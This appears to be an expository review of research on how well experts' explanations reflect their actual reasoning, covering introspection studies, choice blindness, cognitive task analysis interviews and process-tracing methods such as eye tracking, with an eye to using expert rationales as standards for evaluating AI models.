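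People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who read it said it had made the scene more powerful.

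None of this shows how often explanations are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence them. They also acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

### What outsiders can guess

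The third step of the argument rests mainly on an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. Versions of the application differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her likability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, then said how each detail had affected each rating. The experimenters could calculate each detail's real average effect by comparing ratings across versions. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, said how details like these would affect their opinion of someone.

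For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the real effects, but the observers did just as well at .98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations ranged from -.31 to .14, and the observers did about equally badly. The two groups agreed closely on all four ratings (.77 to .99). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same beliefs about what affects people's judgments. Those beliefs are accurate for intelligence because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of it.

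The agreement between the groups is striking, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look because each correlation compares averages for only five details. With five pairs, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -.85 to .9. Each woman also read only one version of the application, so the experiment could not measure how a detail affected her individually or whether she was right about its effect on her. Smith and Miller, in their 1978 reply *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed this study and found clear evidence that people had access to their own mental processes. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people explained their own responses better than observers could.

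Smith and Miller also complain that Nisbett and Wilson stated their position in a way that nobody could refute. Nisbett and Wilson do seem to propose a test, which is that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. But they add that people may beat observers because of private knowledge, as when a man knows that he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back, and that this isn't access to the process either. So an inaccurate report counts against access, but an accurate one doesn't count for it, whether or not an observer could match it.

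An acquaintance told Nisbett and Wilson exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. They reply that the uncle's name was an intermediate result, not the process that produced it. If every step a person can report is an intermediate result, no report can describe the process. Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson's article never defines the process.

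This is a large concession for the study of reasoning, because a reasoning trace records intermediate steps. To learn whether the accountant with the coat puzzle thought of 120 before 96, we don't need her to know how her memory produced "twenty-four."

### Reasons for the wrong face

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but nobody was continuing its experimental work. Their own contribution was choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair.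 After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked for the reasons for choosing it. In three of those six cases, he had used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) immediately. The total was 26 percent counting every swap they might have spotted later, including those they picked out along with unchanged photographs. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have caught such a trick.

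Most people therefore explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone who looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between those explanations and the others.

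Explanations of real choices resemble invented ones, so neither detail nor confidence is a good sign that an explanation is true. This makes it hard to tell genuine expert rationales from invented ones by reading them. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, in which the explanations of real choices are invented too, but the similarity doesn't establish that, since true and invented explanations can sound alike.

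The result is harder to dismiss because it extends beyond photographs of strangers. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with people choosing between jams and between teas, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Still, people rarely need reasons for liking a jam, whereas an auditor or a doctor may have followed a long series of steps and may have to defend them.

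How the experimenter asks for reasons also seems to matter. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 people. For two of each person's three swaps, they asked for reasons in the usual way. For the other, they left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the person back through the choice. The interviewer asked things like which part of a face the person had looked at first, and repeatedly had them picture the moment they saw the two faces, but he never asked "why."

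People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 percent) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33 percent) without them, although much more time had passed. They noticed eight of the 20 as soon as they turned the photograph over, and identified the rest when questioned later. They also described their choices in much more detail. Some said they had compared the faces by mentally laying one over the other, like tracing paper.

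This shows that people often remember more about a choice than a "why" question brings out, but not that they know why they made it. To detect a swap, a person has to remember the face, and someone can remember a face perfectly while being wrong about what made it attractive. Petitmengin and colleagues take the high detection rate as strong support for the descriptions, but they did not check those descriptions against another record, such as eye movements. They credit the detections to the repeated recall, not to the "how" questions. A group that spent half an hour just picturing the photographs might have done equally well. The interviewer also knew about the swaps, although others can check the transcripts for leading questions.

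### What experts say they rely on

Experts have an advantage over shoppers, since their training covers what should influence their judgments. To test whether experts know what does influence them, researchers have an expert judge many cases, calculate from those judgments how much weight the expert gave each piece of information, and compare those weights with the ones the expert reports. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 professional stockbrokers in which the two sets of weights correlated at only .34.

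A low figure like this doesn't have to mean poor self-knowledge. Suppose a doctor treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs, since real patients often have both. Researchers usually invent cases in which the two signs vary independently, so that they can separate the effect of each. The doctor relies on one sign in some cases and the other in the rest, and truthfully calls both very important. The calculation then gives each sign only a moderate weight, so the doctor seems to lack insight.

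Experts do better when they only have to recognize their own habits. In a study by Harries and colleagues (2000), reported by Newell and Shanks, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 invented patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, each showing how much weight one doctor had given to different factors. One chart was calculated from the doctor's own decisions and the other 11 from colleagues' decisions. Asked to pick the three charts that looked most like their own, doctors included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

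Nisbett and Wilson knew that experts' reports are partly accurate, and attributed this to experts remembering the rules they learned. They sensibly proposed checking whether an expert's report predicts the expert's own judgments better than a description of what a typical colleague does. The bar charts come close to this check, because a doctor who knew only the textbook rules would struggle to tell their own chart from those of other doctors who had learned the same rules. The doctors might still have known their habits only as a colleague would, from watching themselves prescribe. About half the time, they failed to pick out their own chart even with three guesses.

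Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Other psychologists agreed only in part. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept that nobody has established an "intelligent" unconscious, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the tests of awareness are often poor, but think the review understates the evidence. Someone who wants to use an expert's explanation as a standard doesn't have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because the explanation is just as wrong if the expert was aware of an influence but forgot to mention it or misjudged it.

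### Thoughts and causes

Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports at about the same time as Nisbett and Wilson attacked them. The usual reconciliation is that people can report the thoughts that pass through their minds, but not what caused their judgments. Hurlburt (1990) makes a similar distinction in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*. He asked participants to describe whatever they were experiencing when a beep sounded, but not to explain it. Nisbett and Wilson had written that their studies could not rule out accurate reports from people whom a researcher had coached, told to pay attention and interrupted mid-process, all of which Hurlburt did.

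Much of the evidence fits this division. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution came to him. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the image but doubt that it explains how he solved the problem. But the division is too simple in two ways.

First, some thoughts cause the judgment that follows them. When the accountant works out the price of the coat, she gets "twenty-four" by taking 20 percent of the "one twenty" she has just mentioned. A record of her thoughts in sequence therefore provides most of the explanation, without anyone having to ask her for one. Reports of passing thoughts explain a judgment best when the person reached it through a series of conscious steps, and much less when it was an immediate impression, like most of the judgments in the experiments on stockings, faces and jam. Expert work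 usually involves both conscious steps and immediate impressions.

Second, people can be wrong about what they thought, as well as why they thought it, even seconds later. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants explained a choice they had just made by saying they liked hair that the chosen woman did not have. They were holding the wrong photograph when asked why they had chosen it, and may simply have described what they could see. Thoughts that people voice as they occur are much better evidence than thoughts they recall when explaining themselves.

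An expert's account usually mixes all of these. Here is an invented sentence from the accountant, describing an audit she has just finished:

> I noticed that the December invoices were all for round amounts and wondered whether somebody had made them up. That's why I didn't trust the manager.

| Part of the sentence | What it is about | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| "the December invoices were all for round amounts" | The case | The invoices |
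| "I noticed" | Her attention | A recording of where she looked or what she said |
| "I wondered whether somebody had made them up" | A passing thought | A think-aloud from the audit, if she voiced the thought |
| "that's why I didn't trust the manager" | The cause of her judgment | Many similar audits that vary the invoices and the manager separately |

She can report what she noticed and what she thought, though less reliably the longer she waits. But "that's why" is a claim about what caused her judgment, which she can't report in the same way. She may have distrusted the manager because of his tone of voice, or because the previous client had turned out to be a fraud, and Nisbett and Wilson expect people to miss both kinds of influence.

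The accountant may even have the order backwards. She might have disliked the manager first, and only then found the round amounts suspicious. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. His looks and accent were the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating because they disliked him. The students said the reverse, that his looks and accent had made them like him less.

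The word "because" doesn't reliably identify the doubtful claims in an expert's trace. If the accountant says the amounts can't be a typing error because they appear on every invoice, another auditor can judge that argument without knowing how she thinks. Auditors can also judge whether round amounts are a good reason for suspicion, even if the round amounts didn't cause hers. An evaluator can therefore fairly mark a model down for overlooking the invoices. But if the model distrusts the manager for a different reason than the one the accountant gives, her "that's why" doesn't show that the two judged the case differently. To find out, an evaluator would have to vary the details of the case and see which ones change each of their judgments, which is much easier to do with a model than with an accountant.

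## What do experts leave out, and can interviews recover it?

An account can be true and still leave out most of what another person would need. The accountant said that the round amounts on the December invoices made her suspicious, but she didn't say why she was looking at the amounts, or what she would have done if only half of them had been round. She may have thought these things too obvious to mention. She may also be unable to explain them, because she has audited so many companies that she no longer has to think about where to look.

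### Why practiced steps go missing

A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the gear lever and the mirror one at a time. After a few years, changing gear is a single action, and the driver can give nearly all their attention to the traffic. Likewise, according to *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review of the mental demands of operating with robots, repetition organizes information into schemas, mental frameworks that run automatically. This frees more of a surgeon's working memory for the difficult parts of an operation.

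This is good for the patient but makes the skill harder to describe, because experts thinking aloud leave out steps that no longer need their attention, and they remember little about those steps afterwards. Koh, Koedinger and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, warn that experts may therefore describe their own skills incompletely or wrongly to the people who design training. For the basic steps in an expert reference, someone a few years out of training may be a better source than the most experienced person, who seems the natural choice.

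Recognition causes a similar problem. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that experienced decision makers rarely describe weighing one option against another. They recognize a situation as typical, and the usual response comes to mind with it. A fire commander sees that a small fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls for a second alarm. There was no comparison of options for him to describe, and he may struggle to say which cues made the situation look typical. Klein and MacGregor found it easier to obtain cues when the expert had had time to deliberate. (Their evidence that experts seldom compare options also comes from interviews, so it would miss any option that a commander considered for a second and forgot.)

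Experts also leave out things they could easily explain. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. She could state this rule, but nobody would put it in an official manual. An interviewer should be able to recover rules like hers just by asking. Steps that experts perform automatically are harder to recover, and the best measurements of how many they omit come from surgery.

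### Counting the missing steps

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation and later interviewed them about it. To list what a complete description would contain, the researchers used cognitive task analysis to elicit the procedure from three other surgeons. The resulting list had 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

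While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 percent of the knowledge items, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 percent of the time. Overall, they left out about 60 percent of the list. An evaluator who judged a model's description of the operation against one of these lessons would probably treat many necessary steps as padding.

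The interviews went better. Each began with the expert describing the procedure unprompted, and the experts mentioned 44 percent of the steps on average. After the interviewer's prompts, the average rose to 66 percent, or roughly ten more steps, which still left out a third of the list. Some of the gain may have come from having more time and a second attempt. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group of experts who described the procedure twice without the prompts.

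These percentages come from small numbers. Three experts each had five decisions to mention, and they missed about 11 of the 15. The researchers also worked from transcripts, so if a surgeon silently showed the students where to cut, it would count as an omission.

People often repeat as a general fact that experts omit about 70 percent of their decisions when they describe how to perform a complex task. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a training course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, makes this claim. The measurement that best fits it comes from *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing past an injury in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from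 memory, five used visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps.

The figure covers only decisions, not everything an expert knows, and it comes from a handful of surgeons describing one emergency procedure. The cricothyrotomy experts omitted a similar share of decisions but only half of the actions. These two small studies in the same field are a reason to expect large gaps when experts describe their decisions, but they don't establish a rate for accountants or weather forecasters.

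Clark and colleagues also report that the interview produced a description about 70 percent more complete and accurate than those from unaided recall, which is a different figure from the first 70 percent. However, only one surgeon had the full interview. The researchers chose that surgeon at random to avoid favoring the most articulate one, but they could still have picked the most articulate one by chance.

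### The critical decision method

The most established way to recover what experts leave out is the critical decision method, which grew out of interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer spends up to two hours on a single event. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 35 studies of how experts make decisions in a particular clinical situation, and 23 of them used this method.

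First, the interviewer and the expert choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor look for a real one, usually from the past three months, in which someone less experienced might have failed. They avoid routine cases because an expert can handle those without being aware of making a decision, whereas an unusual case forces the expert to think. They can't schedule an unusual fire for a think-aloud, so they rely on the expert's memory. Focusing on unusual cases means the method reveals less about ordinary work. Experts also tend to pick the incidents that come to mind most easily, which may be vivid rather than instructive.

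Next, the expert tells the story with few interruptions. The expert and interviewer then turn it into a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point, and often draw a map. Going over the event again brings back details and exposes contradictions. The timeline also helps the interviewer find the decision points, moments when the expert could have acted differently, whether or not they thought of the alternative at the time.

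The interviewer then asks what the expert saw or heard at each decision point, what they were trying to achieve, and whether the situation reminded them of anything. In the firefighting interviews, questions like these revealed that experts used the color of smoke to judge how hot a fire was. One commander had moved a crowd back because he remembered another fire, in which a billboard crashed into the street after its supports burned through. Koh and colleagues cite a guide to the method that advises interviewers to keep asking when an expert says something like "we just knew," because the expert has probably left out a step.

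The interviewer ends with what-if questions, asking what the expert would have done if a detail had been different, or what would have happened if the expert had not acted. The answers can show what the expert expected and which details the decision depended on.

Real interviews are less orderly. Koh and colleagues analyzed 473 turns by an expert interviewer using a related method to learn how biologists conduct research. The interviewer's most frequent move, coded 171 times, was to check what the biologist had just said, usually by paraphrasing it. Sometimes the interviewer suggested a plausible alternative to see whether the biologist would object. Koh and colleagues regard this as a way to catch mistakes and omissions, and it probably catches some. But a busy expert may also agree to a paraphrase that is tidier than what they did.

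### Probing one decision

Suppose the accountant chooses the audit with the round invoices. The interviewer wants to know why she phoned the supplier instead of asking the manager for an explanation. Her answers here are invented, but the questions follow Hoffman's guide and Klein and MacGregor's. She starts with this:

> The December invoices were all for round amounts, so I rang the supplier.

On her first timeline, the phone call comes directly after the invoices. When the interviewer reads it back and asks for corrections, she remembers that she spent ten minutes with the manager in between. She had left out that conversation, though what he said, or how he said it, may have contributed to her decision.

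The interviewer then asks what information she used to make the judgment. She mentions the round amounts again, but adds that the invoices were numbered 41, 42 and 43 although they were a week apart. If the supplier had other customers, their invoices would have left gaps in the numbering. The interviewer asks how the case compared with others she had seen, and she recalls a supplier that had only one customer and turned out to belong to the manager's brother. This explains why she didn't want to go through the manager.

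The auditor says she didn't consider any other options. When the interviewer asks what a less experienced auditor might have done, she says they would probably have asked the manager for the missing paperwork, which would have warned him. The interviewer has to record these two answers separately. Otherwise a later reader may conclude that she compared two options and rejected one, when by her own account she thought of only one.

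Finally, the interviewer asks what she would have done if there had been gaps in the invoice numbers. She says she would have talked to the manager first and believed him if he had a decent explanation. If that is right, her decision depended more on the numbering, which she left out of her original account, than on the round amounts she mentioned.

The interview has turned one sentence into a rule another auditor could use: if a supplier's invoice numbers are consecutive over several weeks, check whether it has other customers, and don't ask the person who approved the payments. Anyone can look up the numbers in the file, but it is much harder to confirm that she noticed them before she phoned. After three months, she may be working out what she must have noticed rather than remembering it, much as people give reasons for choices they never made. Her answer to the what-if question is also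 only a prediction about herself.

### A version for beginners, and for large groups

The critical decision method takes practice because the interviewer has to help the expert find a suitable incident, get a clear timeline and recognize when to ask for more. The U.S. Navy wanted a method that its instructors and course designers could use. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes leading the team that developed applied cognitive task analysis for this purpose. It consists of three shorter interviews that interviewers can use separately or together.

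In the task diagram, which takes 20 minutes or less, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which ones require difficult thinking. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks prepared questions about different aspects of expertise, such as whether the expert can remember noticing a problem that others missed. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a scenario the researchers supply, then answers questions about each major event in it.

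| | Critical decision method | Applied cognitive task analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | One unusual incident from the expert's past | Several short examples, plus a scenario that researchers supply |
| Demands on the interviewer | Must draw out an incident and judge when to probe | Follows prepared questions and fills in a grid |
| Demands on memory | The expert recalls an event from months ago | The expert recalls a scenario they have just worked through, but the short examples can be old |
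| Comparing experts | Difficult, because each describes a different incident | Easier, because all of them can face the same scenario |
| Main risk | The expert reconstructs what they have forgotten | The scenario leaves out cues that experts use in real work |

Militello tested the simpler method with 23 psychology graduate students who had no experience of cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Cognitive psychologists and specialists in those jobs then rated the materials the students produced, without knowing which interview group each student had been in. The results suggest that beginners can obtain accurate, relevant information about how experts think, but don't show how much the beginners missed.

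Using the same scenario for everyone also makes large studies possible. Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, studied 102 anesthesiologists, a huge number for this kind of research. The anesthesiologists worked through realistic simulations of four medical emergencies and had an interview after each one. With so many interviews, the researchers needed a large team from different backgrounds, so they standardized the questions, trained the interviewers and analyzed the transcripts in stages. They also had to overcome social norms that got in the way of good interviewing. (It can feel rude to keep asking a senior doctor how they knew something.)

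An early analysis of 64 transcripts found that the anesthesiologists described different decision processes for different emergencies, which Militello and colleagues take as early support for their approach. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since people who invented their reasons would also invent different ones for different emergencies. The analysis also found that the anesthesiologists differed from one another in how they interpreted and managed the same case. This matters more for anyone building an expert reference, because a researcher who had interviewed only one of them could easily have mistaken a personal approach for the expert approach.

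### Agreement, memory and numbers

Two analysts who read the same transcript should find the same things in it. Militello cites studies from 1987 and 1992 that established the reliability of the critical decision method in this way. But agreement isn't always high. In a study by Koh and colleagues, two researchers independently coded a transcript and reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers only the more common of their 31 categories, and they settled the remaining differences by discussion. They were coding the interviewer's moves rather than the expert's knowledge, so the result is only a hint of how hard such transcripts are to code. More importantly, agreement between analysts doesn't show that a different interviewer would have obtained a similar transcript. To test that, researchers would have to send two interviewers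 separately to the same expert.

The evidence on memory is only partly reassuring. Militello describes a study in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after their first interview. Klein and MacGregor also found that memory for such incidents seemed good even after a year or more, and note that the events were vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and that people had thought and talked about them since. But a person who tells a story many times will tell it consistently whether or not it is accurate. Klein and MacGregor add that interviewees were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished reports, but interviewees who check a report can catch only the interviewer's misunderstandings, not mistakes in their own memory.

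Researchers can make experts less dependent on memory by playing back a recording. In *Getting Inside the Expert's Head* (2018), White, Braund and colleagues had four physicians wear eye-tracking glasses while leading ten real trauma resuscitations. Within a week of each case, the physician watched a video showing the scene and where they had been looking, and described what they had been thinking. All four said this helped uncover thoughts they had not been conscious of before. They may have been remembering those thoughts, but they could also have inferred them from what they saw on the screen. The study had no group that recalled the cases without the video, so it can't show how much the video added.

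Estimates of how many experts a study needs vary widely. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, which gives guidance on designing assessments of surgeons, suggests typically more than 15, or enough that further interviews add nothing new. White and colleagues reached that point after seven cases and used three more to confirm it, but all ten cases came from the same four men at one hospital, and another physician might have raised something that none of them did.

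How much interviewing more experts helps depends on whether they forget the same steps. After prompting, the average cricothyrotomy expert still missed 34 percent of the list. If each expert missed steps at random, two experts together would miss about 12 percent (0.34 × 0.34), and three would miss about 4 percent. If they all missed the same steps, any number of experts would still miss 34 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. Automatic steps are the most likely to be missing from every expert's account, because everyone who does the job has practiced them.

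The reference list has this problem too. The researchers made it by interviewing other surgeons, so a step that all of those surgeons forgot would not be on it, and leaving out that step would not count as an omission. Conversely, if the list includes one contributor's personal habit, an expert who operates well without it appears to have omitted a step. The list is a reasonable way to measure how much an expert's description differs from what colleagues say, but the percentages are not shares of everything the expert knows or does.

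Few studies make even this comparison. The review of clinical research counted 73 uses of interviews but only two comparisons with a gold standard for a procedure. Comparing the list with films of real operations would help with the 27 actions, because a film shows what a surgeon did whether or not anyone remembers it, but would not help much with the five decisions.

Other experts can also judge the results. Militello describes a study in which independent nurses rated findings from critical decision interviews as accurate, useful and specific. The findings included aspects of nursing expertise missing from existing training materials. But if nurses share a mistaken belief about how they recognize a sick patient, they would also approve of an interview that repeated it.

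### Does the recovered knowledge help learners?

An objective way to test the steps recovered in interviews is to teach them. If they are real and important, people who learn them should perform better. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* reviewed six randomized trials of training based on cognitive task analysis, with 213 participants, most of them medical students. In the largest, 100 students learned about carpal tunnel release, an operation to relieve pressure on a nerve in the wrist. Those who used an app based on cognitive task analysis scored 89.3 percent on a multiple-choice test, while those who watched a video lecture scored 75.6 percent.

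Training studies are the most relevant evidence for an evaluator who wants a standard of good reasoning, because the expert's knowledge has to work for someone else. But a lesson can help students even if the surgeon interviewed for it reconstructed every step during the interview. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) looked for studies that measured novices' procedural knowledge or technical performance, and a novice can do well on either measure without thinking like the expert.

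The trials also don't isolate the effect of the interviews. The carpal tunnel app was interactive and let students rehearse the operation in virtual reality, while the other group watched a lecture. In another of the six trials, 16 trainee surgeons learned to examine the inside of a knee, and the comparison group got no extra learning materials. A fairer trial would give both groups the same app, but base one group's content on interviews and the other's on what surgeons say unprompted.

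## What do eye movements and information searches add?

A camera can record where an expert looks first, even when the expert can't tell an interviewer. This makes non-verbal data a useful check on what experts say about their own thinking. But eye movements and clicks are behavior, so a researcher still has to work out what thinking, if any, lay behind them.

### What each instrument records

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. According to *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), the earliest trackers often used contact lenses, but today's can use infrared cameras that participants don't notice.

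Before eye trackers became affordable, decision researchers used information boards. The computer version, called Mouselab, shows a grid of boxes containing facts about each option, and each box hides its contents until the person moves the cursor over it. The program records which boxes the person opens, in what order and for how long. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) point out in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks* that researchers who switched to eye trackers kept the same basic design.

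Researchers need only a clock to measure response times, which they also compare with the length of a model's chain of thought. Many computer programs already log what their users do.

| Measure | What it records | Assumption that links it to thought | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, for how long and in what order | People think about what they are looking at | They look at one thing while thinking about another |
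| Information board | Which hidden facts a person opens | People open the facts they intend to use | They open a box out of habit, or rely on something no box contains |
| Response time | The time from problem to answer | More thinking takes longer | They hesitate, or get distracted |
| Logged actions | Clicks, scrolling, moves in a puzzle | Each action serves the person's current purpose | The same action can serve several purposes |

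Even the most natural of these assumptions, that people process what they look at, is still under examination, as Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two rules and six boxes

Suppose the accountant has time to audit only one of two suppliers. A Mouselab board shows each supplier's risk points, out of ten, for three warning signs, with the most important sign on the left.

| | Invoice numbers | Round amounts | New company |
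|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Supplier B | 5 | 7 | 3 |

She might add up each supplier's points and audit the one with the higher total, which is A, by 18 to 15. Or she might compare the suppliers on the most important sign and go on to the next only if they tie. She would then also choose A, by 8 to 5, so we can't tell from her choice which rule she used. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues argue that process data matter most in cases like this, where rival theories predict the same choices.

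Her search is more informative. To add up the points, she would probably open A's three boxes and then B's three. To compare the suppliers on the most important sign, she needs only the two boxes in the first column. A researcher could guess her rule from the second box she opened.

Now change the points.

| | Invoice numbers | Round amounts | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 6 | 5 | 7 |
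| Supplier B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If she compares one sign at a time, she finds a tie, then another tie, and finally picks A because it scores higher as a new company. She has opened all six boxes, column by column. But she could open them in the same order while adding, if she kept two running totals: 6 and 6, 11 and 11, 18 and 15. Both rules then predict the same boxes, order and choice. The earlier prediction that she would work along the rows came from a guess about how people add, since the adding rule doesn't specify an order.

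To tell the rules apart here, the researcher needs a board on which they lead to different suppliers. If A scores 7, 2 and 3 while B scores 6, 5 and 6, comparing only the most important sign favors A, but adding the scores favors B by 17 to 12. The researcher would need many such boards, because a single choice could be a mistake.

Opening a box also doesn't mean using what is in it. The accountant might decide after two boxes and open the other four because stopping would feel careless. She might also use information that isn't on the board. In her real audit, she remembered a supplier that belonged to the manager's brother, and no search record would have shown that.

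### When the board changes the search

Just as talking can change how carefully people think, an information board can change how they search. Opening a box takes more effort than glancing at it, because it requires a hand movement, so people have a reason to plan their search and remember what they have seen. The grid may also lead people towards a particular strategy. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues warn that people may search differently when the same information is arranged another way, such as in a circle.

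The size of this effect seems to depend on the task. People choosing between apartments and between gambles took longer to gather information with Mouselab than with an eye tracker, tended to search more systematically, and made different choices. When people chose mobile phones, their searches and their descriptions of their strategies differed only slightly between the two methods.

For experts, the labels on the boxes may matter more than the hand movements. Much of the accountant's skill lay in noticing that the invoice numbers were consecutive. A board with a column called "Invoice numbers" would make that clue as easy for a beginner to find as it was for her. Because somebody has already picked out the clues on an information board, it can show how people weigh them but not how an expert finds them in an untidy file.

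Eye tracking avoids this problem because the whole scene can stay visible. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues rate it as less likely to distort thinking, but they add that most of these methods have rarely been tested systematically for distortion.

### The chess players who missed a shorter mate

Eye tracking has also revealed a conflict between what experts said they were doing and where they looked, in an experiment on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. To measure 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3, a person fills the 127 jug, then pours off 21 once and 3 twice. After several such puzzles, people had to measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many used the old method (49 − 23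 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is enough. When a later puzzle had only a short solution, some of them called it impossible.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, looked for the same effect in chess experts while recording their eye movements. The players had to find White's quickest way to force checkmate in a position that allowed two. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows. White sacrifices the queen so that Black's own rook blocks the king's escape, and a knight then gives checkmate. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, is the source for the moves and key squares.

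| | White's moves | Squares that the researchers counted as crucial to this solution only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar solution | Queen to e6, knight to f7, knight to h6, queen to g8, knight to f7 | f7, g8, g5 |
| Shorter solution | Queen to e6, queen to h6, queen takes the pawn on h7 or g7 | b2, h6, h7, g7 |

The five players who saw this position were Candidate Masters, about three standard deviations above the average chess player. All of them spotted the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter, but none found it. After an average of 37 seconds, they all insisted that the smothered mate was the quickest win.

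The shorter solution was well within their ability. Another group of Candidate Masters saw almost the same position, but with one black bishop moved to guard f7 so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move win, and so did the original five when they saw the changed position. The five were shocked to learn that the same win had been available before, and one protested, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

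The researchers analyzed the players' eye movements during the first ten seconds, the last five seconds, and four equal periods in between. While the five players believed they were searching for alternatives, they kept looking back at the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. The players with the changed position divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before announcing the solution.

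The researchers counted h6 as a square for the shorter solution, but the knight also lands there during the smothered mate. Some of the time they credited to the shorter solution may therefore have gone to the familiar one, which would make the result a little stronger than it looks.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention toward information that fits it and away from information that doesn't. The familiar smothered mate almost certainly got in the way, since moving one bishop removed the interference. Whether the eye movements explain why is less clear, because a player who can't stop thinking about the mate will look at its squares regardless of what keeps the idea in mind.

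The players may also have been telling the truth. "I'm looking for a shorter mate" describes a goal, and a player could pursue it by trying to shorten the smothered mate, which would keep their eyes on the same squares. If so, their reports were accurate about what they wanted but gave no hint of how narrowly they were searching. An evaluator building an expert reference from such think-alouds might list "searched for alternatives" as a step and mark down a model that skipped it, although these experts hardly looked beyond their first idea.

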